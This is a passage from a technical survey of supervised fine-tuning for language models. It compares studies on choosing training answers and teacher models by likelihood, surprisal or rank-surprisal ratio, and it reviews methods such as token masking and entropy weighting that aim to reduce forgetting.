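Suppose the student solves a certain problem 20% of the time, and consider only the log-odds of solving it. A correct answer pushes the log-odds up with a force of 0.8, and a wrong answer pushes them down with a force of 0.2. Since there are four wrong answers for every correct one, the total is zero. (This holds on average and for the first update. A small sample may contain too many correct or wrong answers by chance, and repeated passes over one file will fit such accidents.)

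Now suppose the developer keeps only the correct answers. Let Z be the student's pass rate, the sum of p(y) over the correct responses. The average update over the kept answers is then

∇Z / Z = ∇ log Z

so the first step of SFT raises the logarithm of the pass rate. In the example, only the upward push of 0.8 remains. If the student already solved the problem 95% of the time, the push would be 0.05, because the filter would have little to remove. At the other extreme, a student that never solves the problem supplies no answers to keep. Self-outputs therefore teach most on problems that the student solves rarely, where they are also the most expensive to collect.

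Besides filtering, a developer can make a student's own text informative by giving the student extra information while it writes, such as a reference answer to rephrase or an instruction that the developer later deletes. The samples then come from a different distribution from the one that SFT adjusts, so the updates no longer cancel. Training also changes the student if it answers at a low temperature or the developer keeps the most probable of many samples. The student's common answers become more common, which can raise accuracy when the most common answer is usually right but won't introduce a solution that the student never finds.

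GRAPE's candidate answers come from other models, which supply the new information. GRAPE uses the student's likelihood only to choose among several informative answers, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer is the best one.

### One teacher or several

Just and colleagues tested likelihood selection on long solutions to maths problems, after removing those with wrong final answers. They first divided each teacher model's solutions into thirds by average log-probability under the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained a separate copy of the student on each third. Before this training, the student averaged 35.3% over seven maths benchmarks.

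| Training solutions | Teacher: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Teacher: QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable third | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Middle third | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Most probable third | 36.8% | 38.2% |

With both teachers, the student did better when trained on solutions to which it assigned higher probability. Only training on the most probable third improved its maths, and training on correct solutions from the other two thirds made it worse than the untrained student. The most probable third may also contain more easy problems, because the student assigns higher probability to their solutions.

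The pattern did not hold when Just and colleagues compared three reasoning models as teachers: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest average log-probability under both a 7B and a 32B student, but training on them produced the weakest students. Training on QwQ-32B's less probable solutions produced the strongest.

Repetition is one cause. In a solution that computes the answer 177 three times, the student gives the last digit a probability of 16% at the first calculation, 90% when the solution checks the result, and over 99.9% in the final answer. The student can copy the repeated digits from earlier in the text, so their probabilities don't measure how well it follows the reasoning. Repeating a mistake also raises its probability. In the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3", the first 3 has a probability of 4.9% and the second 97.7%. A long, repetitive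 solution contains many such easily predicted tokens, which improve its average. Of the three teachers, Qwen3-32B gained the most from this effect.

Their remedy is to score each reasoning step with only the question and a few preceding steps as context. The method averages the log-probabilities within each step, then across steps, so that short and long steps count equally. When the window covered 5% to 25% of the earlier steps, the scores ranked the three teachers in the same order as their students' results. At 50% to 75%, the misleading order returned. This is weak support for any particular window, because three teachers can be ranked in only six ways and a match could occur by chance.

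They also used the local score to pick one solution per problem from the three teachers' combined output. The 32B student then averaged 72.6%, compared with 65.1% when solutions were chosen at random and 63.2% when the solution with the highest ordinary likelihood was chosen. Training on QwQ-32B's solutions alone gave 71.9%, so using that one teacher achieved most of the improvement over a random choice. The 1.9-point gap between ordinary likelihood and random choice may be noise, because some of the benchmarks are very small. Still, selecting by ordinary likelihood brought no clear benefit with mixed teachers.

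### Improbable tokens that the student ranks highly

Yang, Lai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They had eleven teachers solve 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions, making 55 pairings. They repeated the whole procedure three times. They then tested how well various scores, computed before training, predicted the ranking of the eleven students trained from each base model. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, and reported its absolute value.

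Average surprisal reached 0.49, and surprisal with a local context, a version of the method that Just and colleagues proposed, reached 0.51. Local scoring therefore added almost nothing here, although it had corrected the order of the three teachers in the earlier study. The average length of the solutions, which does not depend on the student, did slightly better than either, at 0.53.

The correlation was modest partly because the student's score did not fall steadily as surprisal rose. Of the six teachers compared earlier under Qwen-2.5-7B, Magistral-Small produced the least surprising solutions, and the student trained on them scored 47.6%. GPT-OSS-20B produced the most surprising solutions, and the student scored 42.7%. The student scored highest, at 52.0%, after training on Qwen-3-8B's solutions, which had an average surprisal of 0.65 nats, in the lower middle of the range.

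Yang, Lai and colleagues conclude that a good solution departs from what the student would most likely write while staying among the options it considers plausible. Their score, the rank-surprisal ratio, expresses this with the token's rank, which is 1 for the student's most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on:

rank-surprisal ratio = sum of token ranks / sum of token surprisals

A lower ratio is better, and ranks above 100 count as 100. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. If it is the student's second choice, its ratio is 2 / 4.6, or 0.43. If 59 other tokens are more probable, its ratio is 60 / 4.6, or 13. The ratio is also high for text that is too familiar. A solution made up of only the student's first choices, with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats, would have a ratio of 10.

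The rank-surprisal ratio isn't a distance, and it can disagree sharply with measures that are. An improbable token usually ranks second when the student is nearly certain of some other token. Such a token is a clear departure from the student's habits by the centred score from the previous section, but good teaching material by the rank-surprisal ratio. A token with the same surprisal and a rank of 60 comes from a position where the student has many options, so it is unremarkable by the centred score.

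The ratio's average correlation with the students' results was 0.86. Yang, Lai and colleagues also tested choosing one solution per problem from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. The table shows their results alongside those from the selection test by Just and colleagues. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Student | Random choice | Most probable solution | Best by the refined score |
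|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Just and colleagues) | 40.7% | 41.2% | 44.0% (local) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (Just and colleagues) | 65.1% | 63.2% | 72.6% (local) |
| Qwen-3-14B (Yang, Lai and colleagues) | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% (ratio) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Yang, Lai and colleagues) | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% (ratio) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Yang, Lai and colleagues) | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% (ratio) |
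| Qwen-3-4B (Yang, Lai and colleagues) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% (ratio) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (Yang, Lai and colleagues) | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% (ratio) |

Across the five students in the larger study, choosing the most probable solution gained an average of 1.1 points over choosing at random, while choosing by the ratio gained 7.3. Likelihood therefore helps a little with mixed teachers, but much less than the ratio does.

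The ratio may not work as well elsewhere. Its correlation depends a good deal on the limit on ranks, and is 0.86 with a limit of 100, 0.70 with 50 and 0.82 with 500. Yang, Lai and colleagues report these figures for the same 55 pairings they use to demonstrate the ratio, so a limit of 100 may suit those pairings in particular. They also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the ratio works.

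### Choosing the answer that requires the smallest update

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, start from the size of the gradient. If two answers to a question are both correct, they prefer the one that would change the student's weights less. Computing the gradient for every candidate is expensive, so they approximate its squared size from a single pass through the student:

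cost = (1 − λ) · a² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · a · q · (μ_A · μ_Q)

Here a and q are the average surprisals of the answer and the question, μ_A and μ_Q are the averages of the student's normalised internal representations of their tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. For a given question, q and μ_Q hardly vary, so the formula gives a low value to an answer that has low surprisal or whose tokens have dissimilar representations. The second condition may offset the problem of repetition, since repeated text should have similar representations, and gradients from similar tokens add up.

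By the earlier calculation, always seeking the smallest update would eventually lead to answers that teach nothing. Hu and colleagues avoid this partly by using candidate answers from 30 other models, keeping only correct ones for the maths tasks. They also draw at random from the fifth of answers that require the smallest updates, instead of always taking the one that requires the least, and they recompute the update sizes twice as the student learns.

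Their method had the best average over six tasks for each of three Qwen2.5 students. The 3B student averaged 52.4% with it, 49.1% with the next-best method, a gradient-based one called GRACE, and 40.4% with the rank-surprisal ratio. The ratio had led in the study by Yang, Lai and colleagues, but it did not lead here, where the students were instruction-tuned and many of the teachers were ordinary chat models.

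The perplexity baseline appears to have selected the least probable answers. The new cost, which depends heavily on surprisal, ranked candidates with a correlation of +0.78 to the ranking by exact gradients, so a preference for low perplexity should also have produced a positive correlation. The baseline's correlation was −0.71. With the baseline, the same student averaged 28.4% overall and scored 18.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 82.8% with the new cost. This gap is better read as evidence that a student learns very badly from the most unfamiliar correct answers.

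A more informative comparison removes the representations from the formula and leaves only the surprisals. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this version did worse than the full cost for both of the 3B students that Hu and colleagues tested. It did about as well as a version that kept the full cost but always chose the lowest-cost answer instead of drawing at random from several low-cost ones. The random draw therefore mattered about as much as the representations. Hu and colleagues attribute the draw's benefit to noise in the costs, though more varied training data could also contribute.

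The main results don't include scores for the untrained students, so they don't show whether training helped. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH for the 7B student before any of this training. After training on the answers that Hu and colleagues selected, the student scored 89.4% and 69.9%. Different prompts and answer checkers could explain some of the gap, but the selected answers may still have harmed the student less than the others did without teaching it much maths. The comparison by Just and colleagues fits this explanation, since two of every three thirds they tested made an instruction-tuned student worse. For a student that has already had extensive training on a task, a familiarity score may largely predict how much SFT will reduce its skill at that task.

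### Which teacher should write the answers?

Choosing a teacher takes less work than scoring every answer, but the most capable teacher is not always the best one. Hu and colleagues compared nine teachers, using only questions that all nine had answered correctly, and found that more accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. In the study by Yang, Lai and colleagues, the correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged 0.23. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 45.0% after training on responses from Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, which itself scored 91.2%, and 52.0% after training on responses from the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, which scored 82.5%.

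Low surprisal is not a good guide to choosing a teacher either. Yang, Lai and colleagues used 200 sample solutions per teacher to try to pick the best two of six teachers for each student. Students averaged 45.6% with the lowest-surprisal teachers, 45.7% with the largest teachers, and 48.3% with teachers chosen by the rank-surprisal ratio. A perfect choice would have given 48.7%.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose measuring familiarity on each teacher's restatement of a problem in its own words, rather than on its solution. The score is the student's average surprisal on the first 100 tokens of the restatement. Because every teacher restates the same problem, the score should mostly reflect how the teacher writes. The researchers compared six teachers by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each one's solutions to the same 1,000 problems. The higher the student's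 surprisal at a teacher's restatements, the worse the student did after training.

The opening tokens of the teachers' ordinary solutions predicted nothing:

| Teacher | Student's average surprisal at the opening | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.00 | 24.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.77 | 14.5% |
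| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.83 | 37.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.09, partly because the openings differ in content. Models usually begin by restating the problem, but three of these six, the two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, start solving it immediately. Jin and colleagues also argue that low surprisal is the wrong goal for the reasoning itself, because high-surprisal steps may be the ones the student needs to learn. On this account, a good teacher expresses unfamiliar reasoning in familiar language. The experiment can't confirm this because it covers only one student and the six teachers differ in both wording and reasoning.

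Teacher rankings also change with training conditions. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus ranked second of six teachers for Jin and colleagues' student, but last of eleven for every student that Yang, Lai and colleagues trained. One of those students was the base version of the 7B model that Jin and colleagues used. The student's earlier training could explain the difference, but so could the number of problems, which also differed between the studies.

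*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports a case outside maths. The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions that depend on a long document, using about 10,000 synthetic examples with answers from three teachers. They measured the result on the CL-bench benchmark, where the student scored 13.7% before this training.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score after SFT |
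|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, but only by 0.1 points. Each score on the 1,899-task benchmark has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the students of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 were effectively tied. It is safer to conclude that six points of extra teacher ability brought no benefit. The teacher that produced the best student belongs to the same model family as the student, which fits the familiarity explanation, but three teachers are too few to establish it.

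Part of the teacher's advantage also disappeared when SFT was followed by reinforcement learning, in which another model graded the student's own answers against a checklist. The students that had learned from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T then scored 24.5% and 24.6% respectively on CL-bench. On a related benchmark, CL-bench Life, a gap remained, with scores of 9.1% and 13.8%. The choice of teacher for SFT may therefore matter less to a developer who plans further training on the same task.

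### When the nearest teacher is not the best

A direct test of closeness requires both the student's and the teacher's probabilities, which on-policy distillation provides. The student generates the responses, the teacher assigns a probability to every token, and training reduces KL(student‖teacher), estimated on the student's samples. Because the data are always on-policy, the relevant distance is between the student and the teacher, and the results apply to SFT only by analogy.

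Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, paired three Qwen3 students with 8B, 14B and 32B teachers. For the 0.6B and 1.7B students, the largest teacher had the smallest KL(student‖teacher) at the start but led to the lowest accuracy after 200 steps. These students had only one training run per teacher, so some of the order may be due to chance. The 4B student, which had three runs per teacher, also reached lower accuracy with the largest teacher (29.3%) than with the smallest (32.7%).

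Acikgoz and colleagues suggest another measure, the share of the student's sampled tokens for which the teacher's signal is positive. The teacher with the highest share was the best one for two of the three students. However, the share fell as the teacher grew for every student, so it was always highest for the 8B teacher. On these nine pairs, always using the smallest teacher would have done equally well.

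Acikgoz and colleagues also found that a student can move closer to its teacher while getting worse at the task. They first trained the 4B student with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which raised its accuracy to 38.5%, within 3.6 points of its 14B teacher. When they then distilled from that teacher, the KL divergence fell steadily and so did the student's accuracy, to 28.4%. The student was learning to match its teacher's probabilities but losing a way of solving problems that had worked better for it. A student without the reinforcement learning improved under the same teacher, and they note that the initial KL divergence did not distinguish the two students.

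### Which tasks the evidence covers

The evidence supports a curved relation between data distance and learning, with a slope that depends on which answers are compared. Correct answers that are very improbable under the student usually train it badly. Among answers from one writer, the more probable ones tend to train it better. Among answers at a moderate distance from several capable writers, average surprisal is a weak predictor of which will train the student best, because style, repetition and content all affect the average. At the most familiar end, the zero-gradient result means that the student can learn only if the data contains something its own average output lacks.

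Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems with checkable answers and from student models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Just and colleagues found that their locally selected maths data also improved results on science questions, by 9.1 points over ordinary likelihood selection, and on hard coding problems, by 2.9 points. Because these gains transferred from maths training, they don't show that familiarity would be a good way to choose science or coding data. Yang, Lai and colleagues haven't tested the rank-surprisal ratio on training data from fields other than maths.

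Hu and colleagues provide the main evidence on open-ended instructions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote ten responses to each instruction, and the student trained on one of them. On IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, selecting responses by likelihood beat the next-best method by 5.9 points for the 7B student but only 0.9 for the 3B student. On LiveBench, a broader test, it led by 1.2 points for the 7B student and had no lead for the 3B. Likelihood works best when one model writes all the responses, as here, but the benefit was still small for most combinations of student and test.

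Maths tasks also have a final answer to check, which keeps the essential content the same while the developer selects for familiarity. Open-ended tasks, such as the question about the spider, have no such check. If a student seldom mentions the animal's possible suffering, the candidates that mention it will tend to be slightly less probable, other things being equal. A developer who kept the most probable response to each prompt could then remove the behaviour the training was supposed to teach.

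## Do low-perplexity responses cause less forgetting?

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from, and reports that general skills such as following instructions fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. If improbable tokens cause much of this loss, a developer could reduce it by rewriting the training answers or by not training on those tokens.

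### Rewriting the answers

Yang and colleagues tested rewriting by training several models on rephrased targets. Their main student was Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In their examples, the student kept the substance of the dataset's answer and changed its presentation. When the answer was one line of code calling a function, the student repeated the line and added a paragraph explaining it.

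| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After original answers | After rephrased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Function calls | 19.6% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Function calls | School maths | 29.4% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| School maths | School maths | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| School maths | Safe replies to harmful requests | 99.8% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| School maths | Safe replies under a jailbreak | 88.9% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
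| General instructions (Dolly) | Safe replies under a jailbreak | 88.9% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Programming | Programming | 13.4% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Programming | Function calls | 19.6% | 3.6% | 8.0% |

The student learned the target tasks about equally well from both kinds of answer, so rephrasing didn't reduce forgetting merely by teaching less. How much it helped varied a lot. It prevented almost all of the loss in maths after training on function calls, but only about 30% of the loss in safety after training on maths. (Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching the replies for keywords, and their jailbreak was a fixed string added to each harmful request.)

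Some of what rephrasing preserved may be style. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare the student's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The student's win rate fell from 66.0% to 23.4% after training on the original maths solutions, but was 66.7% after training on the rephrased ones. A model that has learned to answer in a few terse lines could lose many of these comparisons even if its knowledge is intact. Neither kind of training made much difference to scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

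Yang and colleagues measured model shift rather than perplexity, by comparing the trained model's replies to harmful requests with the student's. The more rephrased answers they mixed into the training data, the smaller the shift and the less the model forgot. But training on more examples of the same kind increased both the shift and the forgetting, so forgetting depends on the amount of training as well as on how far the text lies from the student's output.

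### Perplexity and forgetting on code and maths

Wu and colleagues measured the missing perplexities. The main models they trained were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained each with LoRA on either MBPP, a set of short Python problems, or MATH, a set of competition math problems. For both tasks, they compared the datasets' reference solutions with rephrasings and self-outputs.

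Llama's average perplexity on the MBPP solutions was 4.83 for the references, 1.69 for the rephrasings and 1.16 for the self-outputs. On MATH it was 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the logarithm and would always give a negative number, so these are presumably perplexities in the standard sense.)

Two scores summarise each training run:

target change = (score after − score before) / score before

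off-task change = the average of the same ratio over the other tasks

For a student trained on MBPP, the other tasks were MATH, school maths problems from GSM8K, science questions from ARC-Challenge, and database queries from BIRD. Both scores are relative changes, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as −50%. Each cell in the table below gives the off-task change first and the target change second, in per cent.

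| Training text | Gemma, MBPP | Gemma, MATH | Llama, MBPP | Llama, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −38.2 / −21.8 | −36.7 / −22.8 | −34.7 / −2.2 | −14.1 / −17.8 |
| Rephrased | −3.2 / −4.7 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −5.3 / −9.6 | −1.1 / +4.8 |
| Self-output | −8.1 / +5.7 | −1.7 / +9.1 | +3.1 / +1.6 | +0.3 / +9.6 |
| Reference, improbable tokens masked | +0.4 / 0.0 | −2.9 / +7.8 | −0.2 / +3.2 | −0.3 / +6.4 |

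In all four columns, the students forgot much less after training on text they had generated than after training on the references. The target scores are less consistent. Rephrased solutions lowered Gemma's MATH score and Llama's MBPP score more than the references did, so text that causes little forgetting can still be poor training data for the target task. Wu and colleagues removed rephrasings with wrong final outputs but didn't check the intermediate reasoning, where a student can introduce mistakes.

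Average perplexity doesn't closely track forgetting either. Llama's rephrased MATH solutions had an average perplexity only 0.34 below that of the references, yet the off-task performance loss shrank from 14.1% to 1.1%. The rephrased solutions' perplexities also varied far more, so a few very improbable ones may have raised an otherwise low average.

The off-task averages depend heavily on one test, GSM8K. After training on the MBPP references, Llama's GSM8K score fell from 72.6% to 18.5%, which accounts for more than half of its 34.7% average loss. The scoring program looks for the final number after four hash signs, so it marks correct solutions in other formats as wrong. Another student, Mistral 7B Instruct, fell from 31.7% to exactly zero on GSM8K after training on the MATH references, more likely because its answers lacked the hash signs than because it got worse at arithmetic.

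A general loss of instruction-following can't explain all of the forgetting, though. Fine-tuning on the MBPP references cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 58.5% to 19.3%, but its score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 57.6% to 60.2%.

The training sets also differed in size. All 374 MBPP references were available, but only 327 rephrasings passed the check, and Llama produced usable self-outputs for only 213 problems, presumably the easier ones.

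Another experiment by Wu and colleagues separates familiarity from correctness. They trained Llama only on its own MBPP outputs that had failed the tests. Its MBPP score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but its scores rose slightly on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K and fell slightly on BIRD. Familiar text therefore did little harm to other abilities even when it was wrong. This fits the earlier calculation that training on a student's own unselected answers produces no change on average, and it suggests that self-outputs preserve abilities partly because training on them changes the model so little.

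### Masking the improbable tokens

To test whether improbable tokens cause the damage, Wu and colleagues kept the reference solutions and changed only which tokens the student trained on. Their method, selective token masking, has three steps:

1. Run the untrained student over each reference solution and record the probability p of every token.
2. Mark each token whose perplexity, 1/p, is above 2.5. These are the tokens with a probability below 0.4, about 20% to 24% of the total.
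3. Train on the solutions as usual, but leave the marked tokens out of the loss.

The masked tokens stay in the text, so the student still learns to predict what follows them. If the words in "Move the spider tenderly" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05, the method would mask only "tenderly". SFT pushes up each token's probability with a force of one minus that probability, which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.95. Masking "tenderly" removes 70% of the total force.

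For Llama on MBPP, masking changed the off-task result from −34.71% to −0.16%. The individual test scores in the paper's appendix give about +1.9% instead, but either figure means almost no forgetting. The masks took less than five minutes to prepare for this task, compared with 16.8 hours of GPU time for self-outputs.

Masking works partly by removing training signal of any kind, so Wu and colleagues also masked tokens at random and masked the most probable ones:

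| Tokens masked | Gemma, off-task change | Llama, off-task change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −34.7% |
| A random quarter | −8.6% | −40.4% |
| The most probable quarter | −7.9% | −33.0% |
| Those with perplexity above 2.5 | +0.4% | −0.2% |

The choice of which tokens to mask mattered a great deal for Llama. For Gemma, though, masking a random quarter of the tokens prevented more than three-quarters of the performance loss, and masking the most probable quarter prevented slightly more. Either surprising tokens were not the main cause of Gemma's loss, or its training was so unstable that almost any change helped.

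A small share of the tokens may cause much of the forgetting. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on MBPP, masking the tokens with a probability below 0.001, 6.3% of the total, reduced its off-task loss from 38.2% to 2.9%. For Llama on MATH, such tokens made up 1.7% of the text. The individual test scores imply that masking them reduced Llama's off-task loss from about 13% to 5%, although a summary table in the same paper lists 19.6% for that run.

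The masked tokens also have to be improbable for the student itself. The 2B student's off-task performance fell by 3.8% when the masks were computed with the larger Gemma 2 9B, but did not fall when they were computed with the student.

### Did the students learn equally well?

A fair comparison of forgetting needs students that have learned the target task equally well, because a student that barely changes will forget little. The main results don't meet this condition. Training on the references, which is the baseline, lowered the target score in all four columns, and masking looks good partly because it prevented this drop.

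The learning rate explains much of the failure. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on the unmasked MBPP references at a learning rate 200 times smaller, the drop in off-task score shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and the target score rose by 1.3% instead of falling by 2.2%. With masking at the same low rate, the off-task score rose by 1.4% and the target score by 2.2%. Masking's off-task advantage was therefore about 3 percentage points at the low rate, instead of 35. Its more practical benefit is that it worked at every learning rate they tried, so developers have less need to find the right one.

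The gains on MBPP are also too small to show that the student learned much. With masking, Llama got only seven more answers right out of 378. In another run, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model and reported that the weights hadn't changed. The target score still rose by 2.2%, or five answers, which gives a rough idea of how much the score varies by chance. The gains on MATH were larger, but the search over learning rates covered only MBPP.

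Comparing students whose weights changed by similar amounts gives stronger support for masking. With heavy regularisation, training on all the tokens changed Llama's weights by 0.54 on the paper's scale, raised its MBPP score by 2.9% and lowered its scores on other tasks by 11.2%. With masking, the weights changed by 0.55, the MBPP score rose by 3.1%, and scores on other tasks rose by 1.9%. The student trained on improbable tokens therefore forgot more, although both improved by similar amounts on MBPP. However, this is a single pair of runs, and a milder regularisation setting changed the weights more but lowered scores on other tasks by only 3.5%.

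Larger students may forget less even without masking. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest model Wu and colleagues tested, training on the MBPP references without masking raised the average off-task score by 4.7%, compared with 2.6% with masking. However, masking improved the target score more, by 13.5% compared with 7.1%.

### Surprise when the student is confident

A fixed threshold treats all improbable tokens the same, whether the student spreads its probability over many tokens or puts nearly all of it on a different one. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "confident conflict" and attributes most of the forgetting to it.

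In a pilot experiment, they masked the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and forgetting nearly disappeared. Because masking also discards useful lessons, their final method only reduces the weight of such tokens:

weight = entropy of the student's 20 most probable tokens / log 20

The token in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.05, has a weight of 1 and counts in full if it is one of twenty equally likely options. If another token has a probability of 0.95, the weight is about 0.07. The program recalculates the weights as the student learns, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed their masks before training.

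Diao and colleagues trained three students, with 4, 9 and 32 billion parameters, on 19,000 maths problems answered by a much larger Qwen model. They compared entropy weighting with plain SFT and with several methods that rely on probability. FLOW gives more weight to examples the student already finds easy. DFT weights each token's loss by its probability, while TALR, which Lin and colleagues proposed, adjusts each token's learning rate to the model's confidence in it. These are the results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

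| Training method | Maths average | Change in general average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | – |
| Plain SFT | 66.5% | −3.2 |
| Entropy weighting | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| FLOW | 65.4% | −2.4 |
| TALR | 59.5% | −4.9 |
| DFT | 55.3% | −4.1 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 53.6% | −3.9 |

This comparison comes much closer to equal learning. Entropy weighting kept nearly all of a 23-point gain in maths and avoided about two-thirds of the loss elsewhere. DFT and TALR reduce the influence of improbable tokens, yet the student learned less and forgot more with them, so reducing that influence doesn't reliably protect a model from forgetting. The 4B student forgot less with DFT than with plain SFT (3.0 points against 4.6), but it also ended up worse at maths than before training.

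The general average covers only three tests, so one of them can dominate it. Plain SFT lowered the 4B student's score by 10.7 points on CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and by 0.6 and 1.5 points on the other two. The comparison also doesn't include plain SFT at a lower learning rate, which removed most of the forgetting in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Diao and colleagues explain their result by the size of the gradient, which they say is very large in a confident conflict and smaller when the student is uncertain. When the target token has a probability of 0.05, SFT pushes its output score up by 0.95 and pushes every other token's score down by that token's probability. The gradient with respect to the scores has a length of 1.34 if one other token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.97 if nineteen others have 0.05 each, so it is only 38% larger in the conflict.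 If conflicts do much more damage than that difference suggests, the reason is probably that the update overwrites a single prediction the student held with confidence.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) reaches the opposite diagnosis. It argues that high-entropy tokens dominate the gradient and cause the drift, and it masks them along with tokens where the student has already moved away from the original model. The two arguments use different comparisons, and uncertain tokens do have large gradients compared with a token the student predicts correctly with a probability of 0.95, which produces a push of only 0.07. Both diagnoses fit a simpler rule, that the push depends mainly on the probability of the target token. Gradient size can't show which improbable tokens do the harm.

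*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) makes a third proposal, based on what the student needs to learn. It points out that weighting by entropy favours filler words such as "umm", which many other words could replace. It would keep a strong emphasis on positions where the student is confident, because a mistake there can be a critical failure. Diao and colleagues accept part of this objection. To correct an outdated fact, training has to change the student's confident prior, and entropy weighting would suppress that change.

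### An independent test on translation

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, tested these methods on translation, a task that none of the methods' inventors had used. They trained instruction-tuned Llama models for one pass over about a million translated sentences or passages. For selective token masking, they masked a fixed percentage of tokens, choosing the most improbable ones, instead of masking every token above a perplexity threshold.

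When a 1B student learned to translate Arabic into English, masking reduced both forgetting and learning. Plain SFT raised translation quality from 75.8 to 84.3 on the standard COMET scale and lowered the average of eight general tests from 44.9% to 36.8%. With masking, quality reached only 81.9 and the general average fell to 41.3%. For Amharic, where the student had far more to learn, translation quality was 5.6 points lower with masking than with plain SFT, while the score on the general tests was half a point higher.

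On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, masking made the forgetting worse. The table gives results for training in both directions between Spanish and English. Its last column shows how well the student still followed instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length.

| Training method | Translation quality | General average | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8% | 71.1% |
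| Plain SFT | 87.0 | 55.8% | 32.3% |
| Masking the most improbable 25% | 86.5 | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Masking confident conflicts | 87.0 | 55.0% | 31.5% |
| Entropy weighting | 87.0 | 57.8% | 31.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1% | 35.3% |

The student learned less with masked tokens than with plain SFT and forgot 2.8 points more, or 2.5 points more with Arabic. These results contradict the simple claim that removing high-perplexity tokens prevents forgetting, at least for long training on a large dataset. Scholz and colleagues can't tell what reversed the effect, because the model, the source of the data and the directions of translation all changed between the two experiments. They also adjusted the settings only slightly for the larger model.

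Masking confident conflicts had almost no effect because there were hardly any to mask. About a quarter of the tokens in a batch had low probability and about a quarter had low entropy, but on average fewer than one token per batch had both. The student was usually uncertain where it gave low probability to a token in the reference translation. The student still lost 11 points on the general tests under plain SFT, so confident conflicts can't be the main cause of forgetting on this task.

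Elastic weight consolidation preserved general abilities far better, and it doesn't depend on the perplexity of the training text. It estimates which weights matter most for a sample of general instructions and penalises changes to those weights. Scholz and colleagues found that, for almost every setting of another method on the 1B student, some setting of elastic weight consolidation gave both better translation and less forgetting.

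But even elastic weight consolidation didn't preserve the student's ability to follow translation instructions. Scholz and colleagues suggest that this skill uses the same weights that translation training has to change. Only adding examples of the instructions to the training data preserved most of the skill, with a score of 67.0%, but the score was 33.7% when those examples phrased the instructions differently from the test.

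A developer who knows which behaviour is at risk can also select tokens based on that behaviour. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token by how strongly it indicates a loss of safety, ranks the tokens across the whole dataset and masks the highest-scoring share. The mask is the same kind that Wu and colleagues use, but it can exclude a familiar token and keep a surprising one.

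## Does the KL divergence measured after training explain forgetting?

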